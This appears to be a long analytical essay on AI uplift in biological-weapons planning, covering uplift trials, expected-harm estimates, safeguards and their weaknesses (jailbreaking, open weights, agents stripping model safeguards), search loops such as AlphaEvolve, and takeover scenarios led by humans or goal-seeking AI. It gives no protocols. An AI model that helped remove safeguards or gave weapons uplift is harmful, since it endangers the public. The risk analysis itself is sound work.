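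Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists had to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult virology procedure. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring. Those using the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would treat a factor above two as an important signal, so the result fell just short. Earlier Claude models had produced factors of 1.32 and 1.82. A later system card reports that ten people used the model and eleven did not.

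The plans were still bad. People using Opus 4.5 committed an average of 5.8 of the 18 critical failures scored, any one of which would probably make a plan unworkable. The card adds that success at writing a plan may be weak evidence of success in carrying it out.

In 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview. Twelve biologists used the new model, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Each had 16 hours. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and did significantly better than the internet-only group. Nobody wrote a complete plan.

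These groups are too small to rank models closely. The ten people using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than the ten who used its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in the previous trial. The newer model may have been worse, but the difference could just as easily come from the Opus 4.6 group having one day less to finish or including a few weaker participants.

Anthropic also changed its threshold. The Opus 4.5 card counted an average below 4.5 critical failures as another important signal. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met that standard, but the newer card lowers the threshold to 1.8. Anthropic had called the old threshold highly conservative and said it might revise it, and a plan with four fatal mistakes will indeed fail. Still, it is awkward for a company to relax a test just when its own model would have met the old threshold, and this is a good reason to want trials run by others.

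Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial in which six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three plant disease teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

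Every team in this exercise had the model, so it does not measure uplift as the other trials do, and the graders guessed the time saved. With six teams, one or two strong people could have decided the outcome. But if the result holds up, a good model can substitute for years of specialisation, at least in planning. The same card describes a trial in which seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, though that control group is very small. In another exercise, five teams of three worked on harmful scenarios, and the card mentions no control group. The teams reported that the model gave them moderate to high help, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

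It is still unclear whether experts gain more than novices. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts probe Mythos Preview, and several concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One cautioned that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field, so some of that help may be an illusion. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it helped users more when they knew more. Both findings could be true if novices improve more but experts still end up with better plans.

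### How much of this is plain question-answering

The relevance of these trials to systems that do not search over outcomes depends on what the models could do besides answer questions. In the laboratory trial, people asked questions, showed the model photographs and did everything else themselves, which is close to how someone would use an oracle. The RAND and OpenAI trials also tested people who consulted a model while writing. Zhang and colleagues offered ordinary chat models along with an AI tool that searches the web and writes its own research reports. Anthropic gave its models search and research tools in the trials with biologists, and a model without those tools might help experts less.

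Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on the virology plan five times without a human participant, as an agent with more tools. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, against 4.3 for the people who consulted it, and its plans scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of theirs. The agent was only a little better than the typical person using the model, so it seems that on this task anyone could get most of what the model had to offer by asking it questions.

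Nobody had shown that any of the models in these trials did not search internally, and models such as o3 may compare options in their written reasoning. But in every trial with human participants, the person supplied the goal. A pure predictor that gave equally accurate answers would presumably have helped the participants just as much.

### The trials that are missing

As of October 2026, no published randomised trial of laboratory work seems to have used 2026 models or tested experts. The closest evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI are almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. That is close to the factor of four in the computer-based trial. The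 institute also says it found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. This sounds more worrying than the Massachusetts result but is consistent with it, because a few novices there also succeeded, with and without AI.

The obvious next step is to repeat the Massachusetts trial. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters, who by then knew the first result, to predict the outcome of a 2026 repeat. Their median forecast was a 7% success rate with AI, hardly more than in the first trial. That may well be too low, given how much models have improved since mid-2025, though the same forecasters' predictions for the first trial were far too high.

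The METR essay explains why such trials come out late. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. Finding people who can run such a study well is a bigger problem than money, and adding another model costs little once participants have been recruited, so the essay proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks. Trials with experts would be harder because experts are difficult to recruit, original research has no agreed measure of success, and the work would need closer oversight.

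## From better answers to expected harm

An uplift factor says little about harm until we know how many people would try to cause damage, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. Expected harm is the product of these numbers, worked out for each group of actors and then added up:

expected harm = sum over groups of (number who try × chance of success × damage per success)

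A model mostly raises the chance of success. It could also tempt more people to try, or make a success deadlier.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 novices and 5 experts try to make a biological weapon, and that each novice has a 0.1% chance of success and each expert a 5% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.1 among the novices and 0.25 among the experts. If a model multiplies everyone's chance by 1.42, the rough estimate for a typical laboratory task in the Massachusetts trial, it adds 0.042 expected successes among the novices and 0.105 among the experts. The experts' increase is two and a half times as large, although there are twenty times as many novices. The novices' chances would have to be multiplied by about 2.05 to add as much. The example assumes that every success does the same damage. If experts made deadlier weapons, the gap would be wider.

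### An estimate for lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) fills in a formula like this for a scenario in which one person or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He begins with the people who have the resources to try. Some of them could make a virus in a laboratory, and some of those could also get past practical obstacles such as the police. A tiny fraction of the people who could do both would try in a given year. He guesses that about one attack in five would become an epidemic, which he defines as at least 10,000 deaths.

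He then imagines future AI that raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can produce a flu virus, and helps them write a satisfactory attack plan. The Massachusetts trial found no increase that large with mid-2025 models. The table gives his central estimates before and after this change. The last column is the product of these estimates.

| Group | People | Could make a virus | Would try each year, per million able | Share of attacks |
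|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 74% → 21% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 19% → 60% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 6% → 18% |

The multiplication also uses the practical obstacles, which about 67% of the PhDs and 26% of everyone else would get past. (Righetti's tables label these figures as the share who would be caught, but his totals only work if they are the share who get through.)

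The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are medians from a simulation, so they don't multiply exactly. The 90% range for the 14,000 figure is roughly 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and reached similar medians, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read Righetti's draft first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

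Before the change, biology PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted but account for about three-quarters of the attacks. Afterwards, other people account for almost four-fifths. This shift happens because Righetti assumes that the graduates' laboratory success rises elevenfold while the PhDs' only doubles, and that easier work would lead twice as many non-experts to try. If every group's laboratory success rose by a factor of 1.42 instead, the chance of an epidemic would be about 0.23% a year on his figures, and three-quarters of the increase would come from the PhDs.

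### Novices or experts

Some biosecurity writers argue that trials with novices measure the wrong thing. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they benefit from a new model sooner. People with partial training may get past the one step that was holding them back long before a complete beginner can finish the work, so a company that waits for novices to succeed before tightening its safeguards would act too late. History gives some support to this view. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that pursued biological weapons, had graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher.

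The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill millions, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. Righetti adds that AI makes less difference to people who can already do the work. He cites a 2024 assessment that gave novices at most a 5% chance of making a dangerous virus and highly skilled individuals 55% to 75%, which leaves the skilled group less room to improve.

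This reply gives a good reason to expect most of the *added* risk to come from non-experts if AI ever makes the work easy for them. But it doesn't make novice trials a good early warning, and it leaves out the possibility that experts use AI to make something more harmful rather than to succeed more often. Righetti's own baseline for biology PhDs is only 20%, so they have plenty of room to improve.

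Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model how the likely culprit in an attack depends on the number of steps the attack requires. They assume that a few actors are very powerful and a great many are weak, and that powerful actors are more likely to pass each step. In their model, if an attack happens, the culprit is probably a powerful actor, but weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls.

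Suppose, for illustration, that a strong actor passes each step 90% of the time, a weak one passes 10% of the time, and there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one. With six steps, the strong actor succeeds 53% of the time, and the expected number of successes among the 1,000 weak actors is 0.001. With two steps, the strong actor succeeds 81% of the time, and the expected number among the weak actors is ten. Advice that makes a step nearly certain shortens the chain, which helps weak actors most. However, Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step limits success most. Advice helps little if it leaves that step as hard as before, as happened with DNA assembly in the Massachusetts trial.

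The number of people who would try is the weakest figure in any of these estimates. Righetti finds about two known cases in thirty years of graduates who might have tried to start an epidemic if they could, or roughly 0.01 per million graduates a year. Attempts to assassinate American presidents are about eight times as common, relative to population. He discounts the much higher guesses of the people he surveyed, which went up to 100 per million for biology PhDs. The public record leaves out some plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned.

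How much harm better answers would add depends largely on why bioterrorism has been so rare. Most terrorists may not want to kill indiscriminately, in which case better advice changes little. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues instead that the main obstacle has been technology, and that many people would be motivated if the means were widely available. In that case AI would raise both the number of people who try and their chance of success, and expected harm would grow with the product of the two. In Righetti's simulations, raising the graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Doing both raises expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

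Hersman and Nelson (2026) have since argued, in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, that the focus on lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined, along with chemical weapons and explosives, which involve different technical steps and so need their own tests. Righetti also says that his scenario is only one of several. His totals are therefore estimates for one route to harm, and a model that adds no risk on that route could still add risk on another.

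### The floor and the ceiling

Biosecurity researchers used to sort AI models by which end of the skill range they helped, a division usually credited to Jonas Sandbrink (2023). General language models raise the floor because they bring existing knowledge to people who lack it. In the formula, this mainly raises the chance of success for many people. Specialised biological models raise the ceiling because they could help experts design things that nobody can design now, which mainly increases the damage per success.

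Specialised biological models have no goals. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Evo 2, trained on genomes, predicts genetic sequences. Neither plans or has any notion of its users, so Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking systems doesn't apply to them. The danger comes entirely from what people might do with an accurate prediction.

Righetti estimates that if AI or other technology also helped to discover new viruses, expected deaths would rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000. The chance of an epidemic would rise only from about 1% to 1.3%, so most of the increase comes from deadlier epidemics. Many of the experts he interviewed thought an individual was unlikely to be able to make such a discovery, since professional teams struggle to. That is a reason to worry more about well-resourced users of these models than about lone ones.

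Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), argue that AI agents are blurring the line between raising the floor of what novices can do and raising the ceiling of what experts can do. An agent that writes and runs code can operate a specialised biological model for someone who couldn't do so alone, and it lets an expert try many more designs. They expect agents to help people strip safeguards from biological models and build new ones. In a small demonstration, a coding agent helped one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, weaken such a model's safeguard in a weekend. They judge the danger from that model to be low, since better ones are already public.

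A lack of data may slow this down more than coding does. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 now. But it learned from a public collection of protein structures that took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to assemble. If harmful capabilities need data that nobody has collected, programming alone won't supply it. The GovAI researchers think data may well be the main obstacle but are not sure, and the answer probably differs from one problem in biology to another.

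Part of their argument depends on agents, so it doesn't apply to a system that only answers questions. A language model can still teach someone to run a design tool by hand, which somewhat increases what less skilled people can do. But it can't go through hundreds of designs overnight unless somebody builds a program to make it do so.

In cybersecurity, much of the most worrying evidence concerns agents that look for a weakness, write code to exploit it, run the code and try again when it fails. Those results don't measure how much a model that only gives advice would help a hacker. Measuring that would take a trial like the ones in biology.

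### What forecasters expect

Righetti's formula covers only lone attackers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) provides broader forecasts. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how their answers would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

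The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. With safeguards in place, the 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase.

The 1.5% forecast may not describe the current risk, even though the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Most of the participants hadn't expected that until after 2030, and they may have pictured a world in which AI was much more advanced in every way, not one in which a chatbot did well on a test. The two conditional forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Participants gave a lower risk if half of all non-experts could make a virus than if AI matched virologists on a test, though the first sounds far more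 alarming. The forecasts are probably best taken as rough magnitudes, a few tenths of a percent without capable AI and over one percent with it.

The institute's later survey supports this cautious reading. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the Massachusetts trial and also asked them about outbreaks in 2028. By then o3 had passed the virology test, but the median answer was still 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because they had different respondents and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The later survey explicitly included accidental releases as well as attacks.

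Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing that AI had not helped the novices finish. The median fell to 0.2%, though 30 of them left their forecast unchanged and nine raised it. The researchers also asked for their forecasts if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median was 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift only roughly doubled the forecast risk. We would expect this from the formula if lone novices make up only part of the total.

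### Safeguards for a tool without goals

Safeguards on a model without goals only have to work against people.

The most familiar safeguard is training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers can also place a separate filter around the model, as LawZero proposes to do with its guardrail. These measures should stop casual misuse, but a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, and a filter strict enough to stop the attacker will often stop the researcher too. Determined users also find ways to phrase requests so that the model complies, known as jailbreaking. Most participants in the computer-based trial got what they needed from models with their ordinary safeguards on.

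Vetted access solves part of this problem. The provider checks who a user is and why they need the model before unlocking its more dangerous abilities, which keeps strangers out while letting researchers work. It also leaves a record of who asked what, which may deter some people. Righetti and colleagues recommend it for powerful biological models in particular. But an expert with bad intentions may have excellent credentials. Vetting would probably have cleared the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected, and in Righetti's baseline, biology PhDs carry out most of the attacks.

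Companies that make DNA to order can screen both the customer and the sequence, which makes an attack harder whichever AI the attacker used. The effectiveness of screening depends on how many suppliers do it, since an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes the first serious bipartisan bill in the United States to make screening mandatory. Specialised biological models could also produce designs that current screening misses, though Righetti and colleagues point out that AI tools can help catch them.

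Of these measures, I would expect screening to hold up best as models improve, because better advice does not remove the need for materials.

### When anyone can download the model

Refusals and vetted access both depend on a provider controlling access to the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can run a copy on their own computers. Users can then retrain the copy to remove its refusals or delete the filter around it, and the developer can't take the model back. An honest predictor without goals would have the same weakness, because LawZero's guardrail is part of the scaffold around the Predictor, and anyone with the weights could run the Predictor without it.

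Some developers of open biological models leave dangerous data out of training instead. Righetti and colleagues consider this a weak protection when the missing data are public, because users can add them back, and coding agents make this easier. More than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests for such models, but developers ran them before fewer than 2.5% of releases.

Open weights also make the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.4% estimate less reassuring. The estimate is for a scenario with three safeguards: measures against jailbreaking, mandatory screening in major economies, and a requirement that the most capable models stay closed. If equally capable open models were available, an attacker could avoid the first and third, leaving screening as the main safeguard.

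Righetti and colleagues therefore want to protect data as well as models. They support proposals to restrict access to new datasets on the most dangerous kinds of virus to people whose identity and purpose have been verified. These restrictions can't make public data private again, but if a lack of data is the main obstacle to more dangerous biological models, they would protect the data those models still lack.

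## People who query an oracle repeatedly can do the searching

How much a model improves someone's chance of success depends on how they use it, although the formula for expected harm treats the model's help as a fixed multiplier. Someone who asks one question and follows the reply gets a typical answer, but someone who asks for a hundred answers, tries the most promising one and tells the model what happened can do much better with the same model. In this outer loop, the person supplies the parts of a search that the model lacks.

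### The steps of the loop

Suppose a charity's fundraiser wants a letter that raises as much money as possible, and she has a model that only answers questions. She asks it for ten drafts and scores them, either by her own judgement or by asking the model how much each would probably raise. She posts the best draft to 500 donors and adds up the donations. Then she tells the model the total and asks for ten improved versions of that letter.

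All four steps of runtime consequentialist search happen in this example. The model generates the candidates and can predict their consequences if the user asks, although she learns more from a trial mailing than from a prediction. She supplies the objective, which is money, scores the candidates and makes the final choice. By including the last round in each new question, she makes the predictor part of an agent, which Bengio and colleagues warn a user could do.

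The loop can also go wrong in the way a search does. If the fundraiser scores drafts only by money, she will choose one that exaggerates a famine whenever exaggeration raises more. This can happen even if the model has no tendency to deceive, as long as it occasionally produces an exaggerated draft. She can prevent it by reading the letters before she posts them, which is an advantage over a search hidden inside a network, but she loses that advantage if she looks only at the totals.

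### What choosing among answers is worth

Some simple statistics show how much she gains by asking for more drafts. Assume that the quality of the model's answers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), that the answers are independent, and that she always recognises the best one. The expected quality of the best of *n* answers, in standard deviations above the average, is then

E(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*

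Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single answer falls below *x*. Any of the *n* answers could be the best, and it is the best if the other *n* − 1 all fall below it. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general version of this formula. Evaluating it by computer gives these values:

| Answers | Expected best (standard deviations above average) | Share of single answers it would beat |
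|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 94% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99.94% |

If the quality of answers is normally distributed, each tenfold increase in their number improves the expected best answer by less than the last. Gwern finds in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that the best of ten billion draws is, on average, only about 6.45 standard deviations above the mean.

She can do far better by splitting the same number of answers into rounds. Suppose she asks for ten answers, picks the best, asks for ten variations on it, and continues for ten rounds. If each round's variations differ from the last winner as widely as the first ten answers differed from the average, every round adds 1.54 standard deviations, and ten rounds add 15.4, compared with 2.51 for a single round of 100.

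That assumption is very generous, because a good letter leaves less room for improvement than a bad one. If the spread of the answers halves after every round, the ten rounds add about 3.1, more than a single round of 500 would give. If the spread falls to a third each time, they add 2.3, less than a single round of 100 would give. The value of repeated rounds therefore depends on whether improvements keep building on each other, which varies by task.

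The judge's accuracy also matters. If her scores correlate only 0.5 with true quality, the expected quality of her pick is half the figure in the table. Choosing from 100 answers then gives her 1.25, less than a perfect judge would get from ten. Gwern points out that as the number of candidates grows, the top candidate on one measure becomes less likely to be the best on another, although it will usually still be well above average. Someone who runs a large search with a crude score will therefore find an answer with an excellent score that is only good by the standard they care about.

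A model that gets the same question a hundred times tends to repeat itself. If its hundred answers contain only ten different ideas, the person asking is choosing from about ten.

### When a program does the judging

When a computer can measure the quality of an answer, a program can replace the human judge. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop of this kind, called FunSearch, built at Google DeepMind. FunSearch used a language model trained to write code, whose weights stayed fixed during a run. The user wrote a program to score proposed solutions and an outline of a solution, leaving one function for the model to improve.

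At each step, FunSearch took two earlier versions of that function, favouring those with high scores, and the model wrote the next version in the series. An evaluator ran the new program and discarded it if it failed. Otherwise it stored the program with its score for use in later prompts. To keep the ideas varied, the system maintained several separate populations of programs. From time to time, it replaced the worse half of the populations with copies of the best programs from the rest.

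One test was a well-known mathematical problem, which is to find as many points as possible in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. Mathematicians' best set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The researchers also used FunSearch to write a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it.

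The results seem to come mostly from the loop. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think their model used little context about each problem, and describe it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas. They found that the exact choice of model mattered little. Their results took about a million samples, and on some problems they ran the whole procedure several times and reported the best result. A rather weak model whose suggestions were mostly poor was enough to beat the best known solution, because a program could discard the poor ones with little computation.

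*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch. The user defines the problem by providing a starting program and evaluation criteria, and the system works out how to solve it. Two Gemini models propose edits, with the faster one supplying many ideas and the stronger one supplying occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines of code where FunSearch could handle 10 to 20, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

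AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since 1969. It was also tested on more than 50 open mathematical problems, matching the best known solution on about 75% of them and beating it on about 20%. Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve does better as the underlying models improve.

Google also used the loop on its own computers. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that a new scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another result sped up an important operation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Those last two figures are consistent if the operation took about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving is small, but training a frontier model is expensive, and the engineering work took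 days instead of weeks. These are Google's own figures, and the company has not published enough detail for outsiders to check the savings.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described wider use. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It also raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network could find a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, called one of its circuit designs "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. People fear that a planner inside a network would produce surprising solutions like this one, which came from an outer loop. Google had first checked that an earlier modified circuit still worked correctly, which is easier to do for a circuit than for a business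 strategy or a political campaign.

People outside Google can now build such loops. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and got strong results from models that anyone can download. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

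The models inside these loops, especially the Gemini models, may do some searching of their own, but the loops only require them to suggest changes to a program. The surrounding code does the comparing and choosing.

### Where the score comes from

These loops work on a limited range of tasks. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator and a score that shows how much better one answer is than another. They exclude the search for mathematical proofs because it is unclear how to score partial progress. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments.

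Nobody can score a laboratory procedure by running a program, and each attempt at growing cells takes days. Attacks on computer systems are closer to the problems AlphaEvolve handles, since code can test whether an attack works. But a loop of this kind can make little progress if every failed attack gets the same score.

Choosing the score can also be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. Most of them presumably knew their subjects well. Someone trying to use a loop to cause harm would face the same difficulty and have fewer people to ask for help.

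### How fast a person can judge

A person who spends one minute on each answer can judge 100 answers in less than two hours and 1,000 in about two working days. A million answers, roughly what FunSearch used, would take more than eight years, but if a loop like AlphaEvolve needs 5,000, one person could judge them all in about two weeks. This comparison is rough because few people could judge a complicated program in a minute. Still, it suggests that human judging limits the search less as models improve, because a loop with a better model needs fewer answers.

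The number of answers may not be the main limit. The best of a million answers in a single round is expected to be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Four rounds of ten answers would reach 6.2, under the generous assumption that each round improves on the last as much as the first improved on the mean. A person could judge those 40 answers in under an hour.

A person's main delay is usually waiting for results. If donations take two weeks to arrive, the fundraiser needs 20 weeks for ten rounds, however quickly she reads. A program that scores an answer in ten seconds can score more than 8,000 a day.

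She could save time by asking the model how donors would react instead of waiting to find out, but its predictions would be less reliable than the donors' actual reactions. AlphaEvolve can similarly use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to score with code, such as simplicity. When a model does the grading, the person supplies little more than the criterion, and businesses have obvious reasons to automate the rest.

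### Catastrophe without agency

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that can plan and that understand how power works. People who argue that catastrophe is possible without AI agency accept his account of why such systems are dangerous, but point out that a human user could supply the planning and strategic awareness. In that case, the AI would need only advanced capability.

They illustrate this by changing the story of the machine that would use the atoms in people to make paperclips. In their version, the AI is extremely good at optimising production but can't plan strategically and lacks awareness of its own situation. An ambitious person uses it to gain power. She writes step-by-step plans that exploit its strengths and takes over whenever a decision needs strategic judgement. She also hides what it is doing and deploys more of it as her power grows. In the end, everyone else is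 dead or has permanently lost control over their future.

In a more realistic version, officers at an intelligence agency direct a capable system to break into foreign government networks, manipulate what people there read and create dependencies that only the agency can satisfy. The officers decide when to act and when to stay hidden. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shows that this division of labour is possible. The worm had no goals of its own, and people did the years of planning and intelligence work behind it.

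However, Stuxnet did limited damage to a single programme. It is evidence that people can aim a sophisticated tool without agency at a difficult target, but weak evidence that they could use one to take over the world. The modified story also requires a person working at human speed to steer the system to victory while everyone else fails to stop her. That would be much harder if her rivals had similar systems.

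Proponents add that this danger could come first, since AI might become extremely capable well before it could plan on its own. This claim about timing is somewhat weaker now, because the leading systems of 2026 already plan and act. The argument now matters more as a warning to anyone who hopes to make powerful AI safe by leaving out agency.

### Whether the search argument survives

A good objection is that the woman and her AI together make a system that generates options, predicts their results and picks the best one for her purposes. That system has all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the modified story seems to confirm that search is what makes AI dangerous.

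The story does involve search, but a person does it. If that counts, then bank robberies, wars and most other deliberate harm also involve search. The claim that catastrophe requires search by a person or an AI is much weaker than the claim that it requires an AI that searches, and only the stronger claim implies that we would be safe with AI that doesn't search.

The objection does help show what removing search from the AI would achieve. Fewer things could go wrong by accident, but people who want to do harm would be no less able to use the model. A planner might seek power without anybody wanting it to, whereas in the modified story a catastrophe of this sort needs a person who wants power, has access to the model, and keeps going.

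Defenders of the modified story reply that it matters where the agency sits, for three practical reasons.

A person directing a model may be easier to detect than a network planning internally. The person has to send the model questions, read its answers, move resources around and often recruit helpers. Investigators have experience looking for such activity, whereas no one can reliably tell whether a network is planning internally. A company that hosts a model could also notice thousands of variations on one suspicious question. But a user who spreads questions across several accounts would be harder to spot, and one who downloads a model leaves no record with a provider, so investigators would have to notice what that person does away from the computer.

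The second is prevention. Police, courts, access controls and treaties already exist to stop people from doing dangerous things, while preventing an AI from acquiring bad goals is an unsolved technical problem. People can also be deterred or arrested, or they can change their minds. These institutions have a mixed record, though. States have acquired nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, and those weapons require scarce materials and large facilities, whereas a model can be copied for almost nothing.

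The third is bandwidth, meaning how much one person can supervise. An autonomous system could run many copies of itself at once, but a person can only give strategic directions to a few systems at a time. AlphaEvolve shows that this limit largely disappears when a program can do the scoring. It still matters for decisions like when to hide or whom to trust, which nobody knows how to score automatically. A rich actor could hire more people to make those decisions, but then more people would know about the plan.

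These replies show that stopping a person with a capable tool is different from stopping an autonomous AI, and they suggest it is easier, at least while the person depends on a provider or helpers. So they support the claim that AI without agency could contribute to a catastrophe, but they give no reason to think it would be as dangerous as AI with agency.

### Asking for a plan

People had the same disagreement in earlier debates about tool AI, over the example of a dictator who asks a brilliant machine how to take over the world and then follows its advice. One side argued that a dangerous plan is dangerous whoever carries it out. The other replied that the dictator would still be a human, who thinks slowly and can be assassinated, and that his victims would have time to notice the plan and react.

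A dictator with an oracle could ask it how to avoid assassination, and he would need fewer advisers and managers who might betray him. But he would still have to carry out his plans through armies, officials and supplies, which gives other people time to respond. Someone could also take the oracle away from him, whereas an AI with its own goals might resist being taken away.

The risk depends heavily on what kind of plan a model could provide if it couldn't search. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking their Scientist AI for action plans could bring back some of the risks of goal-seeking, even though it has no reward to maximise. One reason is that picking plans with a high probability of success can resemble maximising a reward. Another is that when a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules, plans that appear to achieve it may exploit loopholes in those rules.

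A harder goal can make an oracle more likely to suggest a ruthless plan. Suppose a user describes someone who has achieved a goal and asks which plan that person probably followed. The probability of each plan depends on how often people try it and how often it works. Suppose 99 people in 100 try an ordinary plan, and one tries a ruthless plan that works 90% of the time. If the ordinary plan works 10% of the time, the ruthless plan accounts for only about 8% of the successes. If the goal is so hard that the ordinary plan works once in 10,000 attempts, the ruthless plan accounts for about 99% of them. An accurate predictor would then nearly always name the ruthless plan, even if it had no goal of its own.

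This works only if the predictor can accurately estimate how well each plan would work. It could learn to do this from its training data for plans that people have tried and written about. For a new plan in an unfamiliar situation, someone or something has to work out the likely consequences. A network that can't do this has to rely on the plan's resemblance to cases in its training data, as the chess network relied on what it had learned from Stockfish.

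The user would therefore get something like a very well-read expert's first suggestion. It could still be dangerous if the user had no access to such an expert, and it might combine knowledge from more fields than any single adviser has mastered. It would also probably be easier to understand than a plan produced by a powerful search, because it would resemble things people have done before.

The user could improve on that first suggestion by asking for alternatives, asking what might go wrong with each, and revising the best one. They could do this in private and quite quickly, but the resulting plan would only be as good as the model's predictions. Checking those predictions would mean trying part of the plan, and someone who tries part of a plan to seize power risks being noticed.

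## Companies, states and markets that steer by AI advice

An organisation can optimise strongly for something that none of its staff would call their goal, even if the model it uses only makes predictions. A person who queries a model repeatedly has to keep the aim in mind herself, but an organisation can have one department set a target, another measure results and a third drop whatever scores badly.

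### A feed that only predicts

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published part of the code behind its "For you" feed. According to X, a transformer predicts the probability that a user will engage with each post, and the program around it combines these predictions into a weighted score. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the version released in January 2026 ranks everything by such predictions, without the hand-designed features that engineers used to add.

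The model estimates what users will do, without aiming to change it. People at the company choose the weights on these estimates, which determine what users see. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, NYU's CSMaP examined an earlier release and highlighted a file that weighted a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answers at 75. The release left out key parameters, so the live system may have differed.

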